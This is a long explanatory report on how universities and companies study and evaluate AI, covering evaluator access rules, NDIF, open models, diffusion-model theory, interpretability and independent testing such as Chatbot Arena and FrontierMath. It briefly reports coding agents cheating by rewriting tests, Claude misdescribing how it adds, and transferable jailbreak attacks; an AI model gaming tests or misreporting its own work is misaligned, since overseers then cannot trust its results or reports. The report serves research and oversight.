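The European Union has done the most to make access mandatory. Its rules for general-purpose AI models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Companies can show they comply by following a code of practice or by other means. According to the European Commission, the code's safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

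Companies that sign this chapter agree to let qualified independent evaluators assess a model for serious risks, unless they have already shown that a comparable model is safe or can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The code mentions kinds of access that go well beyond an API, including activations, the model's reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Signatories also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who test a released model and follow certain rules (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). This promise is close to what Longpre and colleagues asked for.

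The code is weaker than it looks, though. Signatories must give evaluators "adequate" access, a term open to interpretation. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) classifies access levels in an attempt to make such requirements more precise. Companies also select the evaluators, and the evaluations are meant to assess risks such as models helping with weapons. The code therefore does little for a professor who wants to know whether a model memorised a mathematics test.

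### Running experiments inside large open models

Academics can't examine Claude's internals, but they can examine those of open-weight models, although the largest need more memory than most groups have. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) surveyed 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 61% studied models that scored under 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, even though open models with much higher scores were available.

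Their answer is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), the service that NSF funds for examining open-weight models. David Bau's group at Northeastern University helped build it, and it runs mainly on a supercomputer in Illinois. NDIF keeps large models loaded on shared GPUs and runs researchers' experiments there. Researchers write the experiments with a free program called NNsight. One example from the paper works like this:

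1. The researcher loads an outline of Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, on a laptop. The outline describes the model's structure but leaves out the weights, so it takes up little memory.
2. In a few lines of code, the researcher gives the model the prompt "The truth is the" and picks out three neurons about halfway through its 32 layers.
3. The code sets the three neurons to a value of 10 at the last word of the prompt and asks for the model's output. NNsight doesn't run anything yet. It records the instructions as a diagram of which numbers to read and which to overwrite.
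4. NNsight sends the diagram to NDIF. The model there processes the prompt as usual until it reaches the chosen layer, where the service overwrites the three values. The model then finishes its calculation with the altered numbers.
5. NDIF sends back a score for every word that could come next, and the researcher picks the highest. The altered model continues with "lie" where it would otherwise have continued with "truth".

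The experiment shows that changing these neurons changes the answer, which nobody could learn from the model's outputs alone. To support the claim that they are the model's neurons for lying, a researcher would still have to try many other prompts, set three random neurons to 10 for comparison, and check whether the original neurons ever reach that value in normal use.

Several people can experiment on the same copy of a model at once, because each person's changes apply only to their own run. Loading a model is often the slowest part of an experiment, so in the paper's tests NDIF was faster than a private machine for models with more than about 3 billion weights. NDIF also removes much of the engineering work that universities struggle to staff.

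NDIF doesn't include closed models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say a company could offer the same service without releasing its weights, since researchers would send their experiments to the model and get back only the results. Anthropic already had a comparable system, Garçon, for its own researchers.

### Fully open models

Even with full use of NDIF, a researcher can't find out what data Llama was trained on, because Meta hasn't published it. Researchers can find this out only for fully open models, which are released with their weights, training data, training code and intermediate versions.

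The best-known fully open models are the OLMo models from Ai2. Ai2's OLMoTrace tool marks passages in a model's answer that appear word for word in the training data, which is the first step in checking whether the model memorised a test. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matched Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer weights, and attributes this to careful selection and cleaning of the training data. These scores suggest that a fully open model can be good enough to be worth studying, though they don't show that the two models are equally capable.

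Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built the language model Apertus with the national supercomputing centre and released it in 2025. Its developers tried to prevent it from memorising its training text. Training normally corrects a model's prediction of every word in a passage, but for Apertus it skipped some words so that the model would not learn to reproduce the passage exactly. Because the method and data are public, other researchers can test how well this worked.

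The larger version of Apertus has 70 billion weights and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. By the rule of six operations per weight per token, training took about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which would occupy a cluster like Harvard's for more than five months. Switzerland could do this because it had a national supercomputer and was willing to devote much of it to one project.

Marin, which began at Stanford, makes the research process public as well as the model. Its developers post a plan for each experiment before they run it, much as drug trials are registered in advance. They also keep failed experiments public, so other academics can learn from them.

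Fully open models such as OLMo are well suited to studying how training shapes a model, but they are smaller than frontier models and have far fewer users. A finding about OLMo is easier to check than one about ChatGPT, but it matters to fewer people unless it also applies to ChatGPT.

### Whether findings carry over to closed models

Open and closed language models are similar. Nearly all are based on the transformer, and their developers train them to be helpful after pretraining. The best open models are also nearly as capable as the best closed ones. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, nearly matched the leading American models on several benchmarks in mid-2026, according to Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge*. For outside researchers, the gap between these leading models and the small ones that academics often study may be a bigger obstacle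 than the gap between open and closed models.

The best evidence that findings on open models can carry over to closed ones comes from attacks. Casper and colleagues note that researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 on open models. But in the original 2023 experiments, by Andy Zou and colleagues, the attacks worked often on OpenAI's models and only about 2% of the time on Claude 2. The researchers suspected that this was because one of the open models had been trained on ChatGPT's answers and so resembled it more closely. If so, success against one closed model is weak evidence that an attack will work on another.

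Some findings should carry over from open models to closed ones better than others. A method for reading activations that works on ten open models of different designs will probably work on Claude, and Anthropic can try it. A general account of how networks store facts may carry over too. Specific figures, such as how often a model lies or how much of a test it has memorised, depend on data and training that each company keeps secret, so a researcher can't infer them for a closed model from an open one.

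Open models can also help researchers improve tests of closed ones. To check whether rewording questions is a reliable test for memorisation, a researcher can try it on OLMo and search the training data to see which questions the model saw. If the method gets most of them right, the researcher can apply it to GPT-6 through the API, though the error rate measured on OLMo may not hold for a larger model. An experiment on an open model may also predict behaviour that anybody can look for in a closed one.

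### Why developers refuse

Companies have good reasons to protect their weights. Anyone who stole a frontier model could use it without paying for pretraining. They could also remove its safeguards, since fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples often undoes most safety training. Training methods are trade secrets for the same reason, and Lambert thinks competitors can learn a lot from a model's written reasoning.

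Disclosing training data can bring lawsuits. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case over its training data. The risk of similar cases gives other developers a reason unrelated to public safety to keep their sources secret.

Casper and colleagues suggest three ways to give auditors deeper access without a leak. The first is a system like NDIF that runs experiments and returns only the results. It would need careful limits, because someone who collected enough of a model's internal numbers might be able to reconstruct its weights. The second is to have auditors work in a secure room at the company, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear facilities. The third is to bind auditors legally with the confidentiality agreements and independence rules that apply to financial auditors. Casper and colleagues add that employees,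 whom competitors often try to hire, may be more likely than auditors to pass on secrets.

Google took the opposite view in 2021, while lobbying over the EU's AI law. It claimed there would always be better ways to check an AI system, such as testing inputs and outputs, than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues point out that Google gave no evidence.

A secure room works better for a dozen auditors with a fixed list of risks than for thousands of doctoral students who don't yet know what they are looking for. Remote access could serve many more people, and the company could log every request. But the company would have to pay engineers to build and run the service, and the most likely result would be many papers about faults in its products.

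## What university research has explained about AI systems

Most university researchers can work with open models, small networks and mathematics. The case for paying them to study AI depends on whether this work produces understanding. Good evidence of understanding takes one of three forms:

- a prediction that researchers made before an experiment and that the experiment could have contradicted;
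- a mechanism inside a network that researchers confirmed by altering it and getting the change in behaviour they expected;
- a law that holds across models of different sizes and designs.

A plausible story about a model isn't enough, because people can usually think of an equally plausible story for the opposite result.

### Why image generators don't just copy

Most image generators are diffusion models. To train one, developers add random noise to pictures and train a network to recover the originals. To make a new picture, the generator starts with pure noise and runs the network many times, removing a little noise each time.

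A network that did this perfectly could never make anything new. The best possible reconstruction of a noisy picture is a weighted average of all the training pictures, in which each one has a weight proportional to

exp(−*d*² ÷ 2*σ*²).

Here *d*² is the sum of the squared differences between the pixels of the noisy picture and those of the training picture, and *σ*² is the variance of the remaining noise. Suppose there are two training pictures, A and B, and *d*² is smaller by 2 for A. When *σ*² is 1, A gets 73% of the weight. When *σ*² falls to 0.1, A gets more than 99.99% for the same difference. Each step also moves the picture closer to A, which widens the difference, so the process ends with an exact copy of A.

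Real diffusion models sometimes copy a training picture, but they mostly produce new ones, so their originality must come from failing at the task they were trained for. In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2024) worked out which failures would lead to sensible new pictures. Mason Kamb was a doctoral student in Ganguli's group at Stanford. They studied convolutional networks, a common design for images, which have two built-in limits. The first is locality, which means the network calculates the change to each pixel from nearby pixels only. The second is equivariance, which means it applies the same rule everywhere, so shifting the input by two pixels shifts the output by two pixels.

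They then solved for the best network that obeys these limits. It computes the same weighted average, but over small patches instead of whole pictures.

| Limits on the network | What the best possible network generates |
|---|---|
| None | Exact copies of training pictures |
| Equivariance | Training pictures, shifted in any direction |
| Locality | Mosaics of patches from different training pictures, each in its original position |
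| Both | Mosaics of patches from any position in any training picture |

Their simplest example has two training pictures, one all black and one all white, and a network limited to patches of 3 × 3 pixels. Every pixel in a finished picture must have the majority colour of the 3 × 3 block around it. Both training pictures obey this rule, but so does any pattern of black and white vertical stripes at least two pixels wide. If the picture is 32 pixels wide and its left and right edges count as neighbours, there are nearly 5 million such patterns, and the rule allows other kinds of picture too.

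The theory predicts individual pictures, so Kamb and Ganguli could test it directly. They gave their formula and a trained network the same starting noise and compared the two results. Their measure, *r*², is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a prediction no better than a plain picture in the average colour. They tested two convolutional designs on four standard collections of small pictures of handwritten digits, clothes, everyday objects and faces. The median *r*² was between 0.89 and 0.96 for each combination of design and collection. For one design on faces, they got the best match by dropping equivariance, probably because eyes and mouths appear in similar places in every photograph and the network could learn those positions.

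These figures have two minor weaknesses. The paper gives the median for CIFAR-10, the collection of everyday objects, as 0.95 in the abstract, 0.94 in the introduction and 0.90 in the detailed results. Kamb and Ganguli also adjusted the patch size at each stage to suit the trained network, so they needed the network before they could predict its pictures. But one adjustable number per stage can't by itself reproduce the thousands of pixel values in each picture.

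The theory also explains why image generators make familiar mistakes such as drawing people with too many fingers. Networks trained on pictures of clothes produced trousers with three legs, and the formula produced the same three-legged trousers from the same noise. In the late stages of generation, the patches are less than about five pixels across, so nothing keeps the number of legs consistent between parts of the picture further apart than that.

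### How the theory did on other networks

Commercial image generators also use attention, which lets distant parts of a picture influence each other and so breaks the assumption of locality. Kamb and Ganguli compared their formula with a public network that uses attention on 100 pictures, and the median *r*² fell to 0.77. The formula for a perfect network, which only copies, scored 0.48. In the largest group of pictures, the network seemed to have turned the mosaic that the theory predicted into a recognisable object. Finn, Keller and colleagues at Harvard's Kempner Institute have begun to extend the theory to attention in *Origins of Creativity in Attention Based Diffusion Models* (2025).

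Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood (2026) ran a harder test in *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections*. They rebuilt several such formulas and compared them with a different standard network. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10.

| What they used to predict the network's pictures | *r*² | Mean squared error (× 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Another trained network | 0.93 | 1.51 |
| Their own best formula | 0.76 | 3.70 |
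| A linear filter | 0.72 | 5.45 |
| Kamb and Ganguli's formula | 0.66 | 6.10 |
| The perfect network | −0.14 | 17.90 |

The linear filter, which uses only the average training picture and the correlations between pixels, did better than Kamb and Ganguli's patch-based formula. But the filter's pictures are oversaturated, and Niedoba and colleagues, who have a competing formula of their own, judged by eye that the patch formulas' pictures were closer to the network's. Kamb and Ganguli's formula is very accurate for networks that meet its assumptions and mediocre for at least some that don't. In the top row, two separately trained networks turned the same noise into nearly the same pictures, so there is something regular to explain.

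Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) disagree with other researchers about the cause of locality, arguing in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* that it comes from the pictures rather than the network's design. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar, so even the best linear filter relies mostly on nearby pixels. On specialised collections of pictures, the patterns of influence between pixels differed drastically.

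Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, found that neither the training data nor locality, the limit on how far apart pixels can be and still influence each other, is enough to explain how diffusion models create new images. They trained variants of one network on the same 1,000 photographs of faces and started each from the same noise. The standard version, which shrinks the picture three times, produced new, fairly realistic faces. A version that shrank it four times, letting more distant pixels influence each other, mostly copied the training photographs. A version with two shrinking steps produced badly distorted faces, and one with three steps but less capacity produced blurred faces. The data can't be the whole cause of these differences because every version had the same data. Locality can't be either, because pixels could influence each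 other over the same distance in the standard and blurred versions. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) also suggests that both the data and the network's design probably matter.

In Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Uncover Hidden Ingredients Behind AI Creativity* (2025), the physicist Giulio Biroli called the theory a very important part of the story but "not the whole story". The Simons Foundation publishes the magazine and also funds Ganguli. Biroli's judgement has held up. The argument that a perfect network would only copy is secure, and so is the link between a network's limits and its originality. Physicists are still building on the theory, for instance in *Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026).

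*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) makes a less detailed prediction that covers text as well as pictures. It treats both as the product of nested rules, like a grammar that builds phrases out of words and sentences out of phrases. The theory predicts that a diffusion model trained on too little data will follow the rules over short stretches but not over the whole, and that the stretches will lengthen with more training. Experiments on web text and photographs confirmed this. The theory can't predict a particular picture or sentence.

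### A theory of training

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) make a much broader claim in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They offer five lines of evidence that a theory of how neural networks learn is emerging, which they call "learning mechanics" by analogy with branches of physics. Most of the 14 co-authors, who include Kamb, work at universities.

| Line of evidence | Example | What researchers have learned |
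|---|---|---|
| Simplified networks that mathematicians can solve exactly | Networks without any non-linear steps | Training picks up the strongest patterns in the data first |
| Extreme cases | Networks with infinitely many neurons in each layer | Training can either reshape a network's internal representations or barely change them, depending on how researchers scale the output |
| Simple laws found by measurement | Scaling laws | Error falls predictably as size, data and compute increase |
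| Training settings that researchers can separate | The learning rate and the network's width | The best learning rate for a small model can carry over to a large one |
| Behaviour that different systems share | Diffusion models of different designs | The same noise leads to nearly the same picture |

Another of the measured laws, the "edge of stability", shows how this research works. During training, each step changes the weights by an amount that depends on the learning rate, *η*, which the developer chooses. Sharpness, *S*, measures how steeply the error curves upwards in its most curved direction. Suppose that in this direction the error is ½*Sw*², where *w* is the distance from the bottom of the valley. One training step then changes *w* to

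*w* − *ηSw* = (1 − *ηS*)*w*.

If the learning rate *η* is 0.02 and the sharpness *S* is 90, each step multiplies *w* by −0.8, so the weights cross the valley but end up closer to the bottom. If *S* is 110, each step multiplies *w* by −1.2, and the weights move further away every time. The threshold is *S* = 2/*η*, which is 100 in this example. The textbook advice is therefore to choose a learning rate small enough to keep the sharpness below 2/*η*.

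In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues trained real networks of three designs at several learning rates and found that sharpness rose to about 2/*η* and then hovered there while the error kept falling. When they changed the learning rate, the plateau moved to the new value of 2/*η*. Later work explained why training doesn't break down. A real valley isn't a perfect parabola, and jumping from side to side pushes the weights towards flatter ground, which lowers the sharpness again. In 2025 Cohen and colleagues showed that a fairly simple equation with a penalty for curvature closely predicts the path the weights take. A higher learning rate therefore speeds up training and also steers the network towards flatter solutions.

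This result meets all three standards, within limits. Its simplest form applies when each training step uses the whole dataset, but companies train on small random batches with more complicated methods. Simon and colleagues say that nobody has a quantitative explanation of why sharpness rises in realistic networks.

The theory of scaling laws has a similar gap. Ganguli writes that a theoretical explanation of how language models improve with more data has recently emerged, but Simon and colleagues say that no theory can yet reliably predict how fast the error will fall before someone measures it.

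### The complaint that theory has changed little

Critics of this research most often say that engineers don't need it. Simon and colleagues largely concede the point, writing that theory "plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning".

The best example of academic theory helping AI developers is the transfer of learning rates from small models to large ones. The best learning rate usually falls as a network gets wider, so a rate that suits a small model is wrong for a large one. Nobody can afford to repeat a frontier training run 20 times to find the right rate. A method called μP rescales the network so that the best rate stays nearly constant, which lets developers find it on a small model. μP builds on the idea of scaling down a network's output, which came from academic theorists who studied very wide networks. Greg Yang and colleagues, working largely at Microsoft,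 turned that idea into a practical method.

Sceptics reply that engineers could have found such rules by trying several sizes and plotting the results, and that theorists have mostly explained what practitioners already knew. That criticism is fair for much of the list, but less so for the edge of stability, which contradicted what the textbooks led people to expect.

Simon and colleagues also address the objection that AI will explain itself before people can. In April 2026 they answered that AI working alone was unlikely to do so suddenly, which looks less certain after the year's results in mathematics. They also answered that people who want to oversee AI need a theory they can follow themselves, whoever finds it, and this still holds.

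Even a complete theory of this kind would leave out much of what the public needs to know. Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, interpretability to biology and the study of a model's behaviour to psychology. They accept that learning mechanics is too low-level to settle questions about meaning on its own. A developer might use it to train a model efficiently, but an auditor couldn't use it to find out whether Claude had recognised a programming problem as a test.

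### The Simons collaboration

Ganguli leads the Simons Collaboration on the Physics of Learning and Neural Computation, which is meant to develop this physics. The Simons Foundation lists 17 members at 11 institutions, including Academia Sinica, a national research academy in Taiwan, though other descriptions mention 12 universities. The members include Yann LeCun of New York University, and Florent Krzakala and Lenka Zdeborová of EPFL in Switzerland.

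The collaboration gets up to $2 million a year for four years, with a possible three-year extension. That is about $118,000 a year per member, including university overheads, or roughly the cost of one postdoctoral researcher.

The collaboration's announcement lists aims but no publications, so its results are hard to separate from what its members would have published anyway. Kamb and Ganguli posted their theory before the collaboration began in 2025. Simon and colleagues cite work by several members, including a 2026 paper by Maissam Barkeshli and colleagues on whether scaling laws depend on a network's design and training method, and research by Cengiz Pehlevan on how very wide networks learn. It is too early to judge whether the funding has sped up this work.

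### How a language model tracks beliefs

Universities have also produced strong results in interpretability, which examines what one trained network does, whereas theories of training describe networks in general. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira et al., 2025) studies how language models handle stories in which characters know different things. The research was led from Northeastern University, and David Bau was a co-author.

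In a typical story, Bob fills one container with beer, Carla fills another with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The correct answer to "What does Carla believe her container holds?" is "coffee", and the correct answer to the same question about Bob's container is "unknown".

Prakash and colleagues proposed that the model labels each character, container and drink by order of appearance. In their account, when the question arrives, the model retrieves the label "second drink" and uses it to look up the word "coffee", rather than carrying the word straight from the story to the answer. The process is like finding a page number in an index and then turning to the page.

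To test this, they ran Meta's Llama-3-70B on pairs of stories. In the first story, the right answer was coffee, the second drink mentioned. The second story reversed the order of the characters and containers and changed the drinks, so the right answer was tea, the first drink mentioned. They then copied the model's internal state at the end of the prompt from the run on the second story into the run on the first, one layer at a time.

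If the copied state contained the word itself, the model should now answer "tea". If it contained only the label "first drink", the model should look up the first drink in the original story and answer "beer", which is wrong for both questions. Copying any layer from 34 to 52 consistently produced "beer", while copying a layer after 56 produced "tea" in all 80 cases. The model therefore looks up the word somewhere between layers 52 and 56.

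The "beer" result is the most convincing part, because without the theory there would be little reason to expect that answer. But the stories follow a fixed template, and Prakash and colleagues used only cases that the model had already answered correctly, so the results don't explain its mistakes. With 80 successes out of 80, the true success rate for similar stories is very probably above 95%, but it may be lower for a long novel or a real conversation.

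They found the same mechanism in Llama-3.1-405B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, and on a second set of stories written by other researchers. At the precision they used, the 405B model needs at least six 80-gigabyte GPUs, more than most academic groups have. They wrote the experiments in NNsight, which NDIF also uses.

### Company research on the same questions

Mechanistic interpretability is closely associated with Anthropic, as Simon and colleagues note, although more university groups now work on it. In March 2025 Anthropic published a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its smaller models at the time. Its researchers trained a more readable substitute for parts of the model and used it to trace the steps from a prompt to an answer. For a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, they found an intermediate step that represented Texas. When they replaced the representation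 of Texas with that of California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

The same study looked at addition, which university researchers had examined a month earlier in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025). They proposed that language models represent a number as a point on a helix, which combines a straight line with several circles. The circles work like a clock face. On a circle with ten positions, 7 is seven-tenths of a turn and 8 is eight-tenths. Adding the angles gives one and a half turns, which ends at position 5, the last digit of 15. A formula with nine adjustable numbers described the model's internal state at some layers better than a general statistical summary with 27. The researchers found evidence of the same method in three models.

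Anthropic found that Claude added two numbers along parallel paths, one for the approximate size of the answer and one for its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, Claude described the method taught in schools. Anthropic's finding is broadly compatible with the university's, since the straight line of the helix carries the size and a circle carries the last digit. Because the company and the university studied different models, their agreement is better evidence of a general mechanism than either result alone.

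No outsider could have done this study, because it required access to Claude's weights. Researchers can also apply Anthropic's tracing method to almost any short prompt, whereas Prakash and colleagues had to design a new experiment for each part of one mechanism. But Anthropic's researchers acknowledged that the method gave a satisfying explanation for only a minority of the prompts they tried. They had to check each explanation by changing the model, as academics do.

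The university groups had an advantage because others could check their work using the published code and stories. But this came from choosing open models, and Anthropic could have studied Llama too. Nothing technical prevented a company from producing any of the university results described here.

### University methods that companies use

Universities have also changed how companies build models. The most important example is the diffusion model. Ganguli co-wrote the 2015 paper that introduced the idea, which came from an attempt to reverse the way order decays into disorder in physics. Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel at Berkeley made it work well for pictures in 2020. DALL·E, Imagen and Stable Diffusion are diffusion models.

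FlashAttention, developed mainly at Stanford in 2022, speeds up attention, the central operation in a transformer. Attention is slow partly because the GPU spends a lot of time moving numbers between its large, slow memory and its small, fast one. FlashAttention computes exactly the same result in blocks that fit in the fast memory, so it moves fewer numbers. It is now built into PyTorch, the software that most AI developers use.

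Direct preference optimization, also from Stanford, simplified the training that makes models helpful. Companies used to collect people's choices between pairs of answers, train a second model to score answers in line with those choices, and then train the language model to get high scores. In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues showed that the ideal language model under this scheme already contains the scores. The score of an answer *y* is

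*β* log(*p*(*y*) ÷ *p*<sub>0</sub>(*y*)) + *c*,

where *p*(*y*) is the probability that the trained model gives to the answer, *p*<sub>0</sub>(*y*) is the probability before this training, *β* sets how far the model may move from its starting point, and *c* depends only on the question. When two answers to the same question are compared, *c* cancels out, so developers can train on the pairs directly and don't need the second model. Meta used the method for Llama 3.

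This last case is closest to Ganguli's argument, because the improvement came from algebra and could be tested without a frontier model. FlashAttention is good engineering but explains little about how a network reaches its answers. Companies made all three methods much more useful by running them at a scale that universities couldn't afford.

### Necessary or useful

The record doesn't show that society needs universities to get this understanding. Companies produced the best-known scaling laws, the practical version of μP and the most detailed studies of Claude. Kamb and Ganguli note that Niedoba and colleagues developed a similar patch-based theory at the same time. The 2026 test had three authors, two of whom were affiliated with both a university and a company.

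Companies had less reason to do some of this work, though. An image company facing copyright claims would probably not want to publish a theory that describes its generated pictures as mosaics of training pictures. No one makes money by finding out how Llama tracks the beliefs of Bob and Carla, either. Without universities, such results would probably have come later, and some might have stayed private.

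The argument over Kamb and Ganguli's theory is the best evidence that university research adds to the understanding of AI systems. Within 18 months, researchers at the Hebrew University, the University of British Columbia and elsewhere had rebuilt the formula, tested it on other networks and challenged its explanation. This work required public formulas and networks, as well as people whose careers reward them for finding fault with a famous result.

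These results are therefore useful, although none of them explains a dangerous behaviour in a current frontier model. The work was also cheap by the standards of the field. Kamb had a graduate fellowship from the National Science Foundation, and Ganguli had one of its grants for early-career professors and money from two private funders, the Simons Foundation and Schmidt Sciences.

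## Who tests AI systems independently and how well

Someone has to test an AI product to find out whether it is safe and as capable as its maker claims, because research on how neural networks learn can't settle that. Few tests of leading models are fully independent of the developer, and universities seem to do hardly any of the testing before release. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked OpenAI who had tested its o3 model in advance, the company mentioned the American and British government institutes and three private evaluators (METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs), but no university.

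### How an evaluation can go wrong

Suppose a university group wants to know how often an AI coding agent cheats by rewriting the tests that check its work instead of fixing the program. The group has to choose a question, build an evaluation, run the model, score the results and publish them. A developer's interests, limited access to the model or lack of money can distort the result at each step.

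A developer would rather publish how many bugs its coding agent fixes than how often it cheats, because bug fixes sell the product. A university group can measure cheating, but only on its own tasks. It would be more useful to know how often the agent cheats when working for paying customers, and only the company has those records.

To build the test, the group writes 200 programming tasks that can't be solved honestly, so any agent that passes one must have cheated. If each task takes a programmer three hours at $100 an hour, the test costs $60,000, about a postdoc's yearly salary. A group without that money will probably reuse an old public test, which may have been in the model's training data.

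An AI agent's test results depend on its instructions and tools, how long it may work, and which version of the model it uses. A developer knows which settings suit its own model but may run competitors' models on default settings. Outside evaluators sometimes don't get the final version. The evaluators who later became METR tested an early GPT-4, and *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes their warning that they couldn't reliably judge the model's dangers without testing the final version and fine-tuning it themselves.

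A group that can afford only one attempt at each task will get an imprecise estimate of how often an agent cheats. If the agent cheats in 4 of 200 runs, the true rate could be between about 0.5% and 5%. Even if it cheats in none of them, the true rate could be as high as 1.5%, which would mean 15,000 cases of cheating a day in a product that handles a million daily tasks.

Scoring requires a definition of cheating. An agent that corrects a faulty test may be cheating or helping. A developer who has seen the results can decide that the unfavorable tasks were badly written and drop them. Reading every transcript takes days, so many groups use a language model to judge them, sometimes one from the company whose agent they are testing.

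A developer can choose which figures to publish, and it can end up with a flattering one even if each choice it makes in testing and reporting is defensible. An evaluator under contract may need the company's permission to publish, while a professor can usually publish without anyone's permission.

### Private tests on a public ranking

The best-documented example of selective publication concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can type a prompt, read two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with a statistical model in which the chance that model A beats model B is

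1 ÷ (1 + 10<sup>(*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>) ÷ 400</sup>),

where *R*<sub>A</sub> and *R*<sub>B</sub> are their scores. A lead of 50 points means that A wins about 57% of the time, and a lead of 100 means 64%. Companies advertise their positions in the ranking, and journalists report them.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined about 2 million Chatbot Arena contests, involving 243 models from 42 developers, between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that the Arena let some companies test several unreleased versions of a model under false names and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested 10. The paper found no private tests by academic labs.

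Publishing only the best of several scores inflates the ranking even if the versions are identical, because chance affects each score. To show this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a small model without telling the Arena. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way. With that much error, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points above its true level.

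The paper's simulations gave larger gains, but its figures for them are inconsistent: about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. Either way, most of the gain would come from real differences between versions. This weakens the accusation, because a company that builds 27 versions and releases the best one has a better model and mostly deserves its higher score.

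The Arena's organisers made this argument in their reply. They called the simulation misleading, said that any developer could submit as many models as it liked, and pointed out that they had described private testing in a public policy. They also objected that the study undercounted open models, whose share of contests they put at about 41%. The final paper gives a total of 38.6%, close to the organisers' figure, with 29.7% for open-weight models and 8.9% for fully open ones. The organisers accepted a recommendation to change how the site chooses which models to show.

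Their argument fails if the company releases a different model from the one it tested. An experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, reached second place on the Arena. When the Arena tested the version that people could download, it came 32nd.

Companies also benefited from the Arena's data, because developers can see the prompts that users send to their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 68 times as much as the leading academic and nonprofit labs combined. To measure the benefit, the researchers fine-tuned a model on mixtures with different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on a test built from Arena prompts from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks, so the extra data mainly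 taught it to please the Arena's users.

This study was not independent either. Eight of its 13 authors worked for Cohere, a company whose models compete on the Arena, and most of the others came from universities. It began after Cohere noticed that the site was showing one of its open-weight models less often than closed ones. The paper discloses all this. Cohere had a grievance, but it also had staff, money and private data from its own models on the site that a university group would have lacked. Most of the contests it analysed came from public files, so anyone, including the Arena's organisers, could check much of the analysis.

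### From a Berkeley project to a company

Students and professors at the University of California, Berkeley, started Chatbot Arena in 2023. In 2025 its leaders turned it into a company and raised $100 million from investors, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the University of California's own investment fund. The company now sells evaluations to AI developers.

The developers don't employ the Arena's staff and can't remove a bad score for a released model, so the public ranking still has some independence. But the companies the Arena ranks are now also its customers. An evaluator in this position can favor them without falsifying votes, by giving them more private tests or being slow to change a rule that suits them.

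The conversion also had advantages, because a popular ranking needs engineers to keep it running and money to pay for the models' answers. Singh and colleagues acknowledge how much work the organisers had to do as developers kept asking them to add models. The Arena was still a university project when the private tests took place, so being based at a university had not stopped it from favouring large companies. This may be because a ranking without the most famous models would have attracted few users.

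### A benchmark that OpenAI paid for

Epoch AI, the nonprofit whose database supplies the counts of notable models, announced FrontierMath in November 2024. It is a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems written by professional mathematicians. The following month OpenAI reported that o3 had solved over 25% of them, and no earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch AI disclosed only after OpenAI's report that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

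Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, lead author on the compute divide study and then a leader of Epoch AI, admitted that Epoch should have been more open and said its contract had prevented earlier disclosure. OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could see nearly all the questions and answers. It had agreed verbally not to train on them.

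As a check, Epoch AI withheld from OpenAI the solutions to 50 problems. If a model did much better on the other problems than on these 50, its score would be suspect. But the check can catch only a large difference. A model that solves 12 of the 50 could have a true success rate anywhere from 13% to 38%.

In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released to the public, which scored about 10%. OpenAI may have got its higher score by using more computing power, a different version of the model or a different selection of problems, so the gap doesn't prove that it cheated. The lower score mattered because customers would be using the public version. Epoch AI had compromised its independence by hiding OpenAI's sponsorship, but it still published a result that embarrassed OpenAI. It could do so because its staff ran the test themselves and controlled the publication.

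Without OpenAI's money, the benchmark would probably have been smaller. A university group that wanted to pay mathematicians for 300 original problems would have faced the same choice of sponsors, though a public funder would not have received the answers.

### When outsiders check a company's conclusions

Outsiders and companies rarely examine the same question with similar information, so there is little evidence on how often they reach different conclusions. The best comparisons from 2026 come from METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, which deal with the danger that AI could automate AI research and so speed up its own development.

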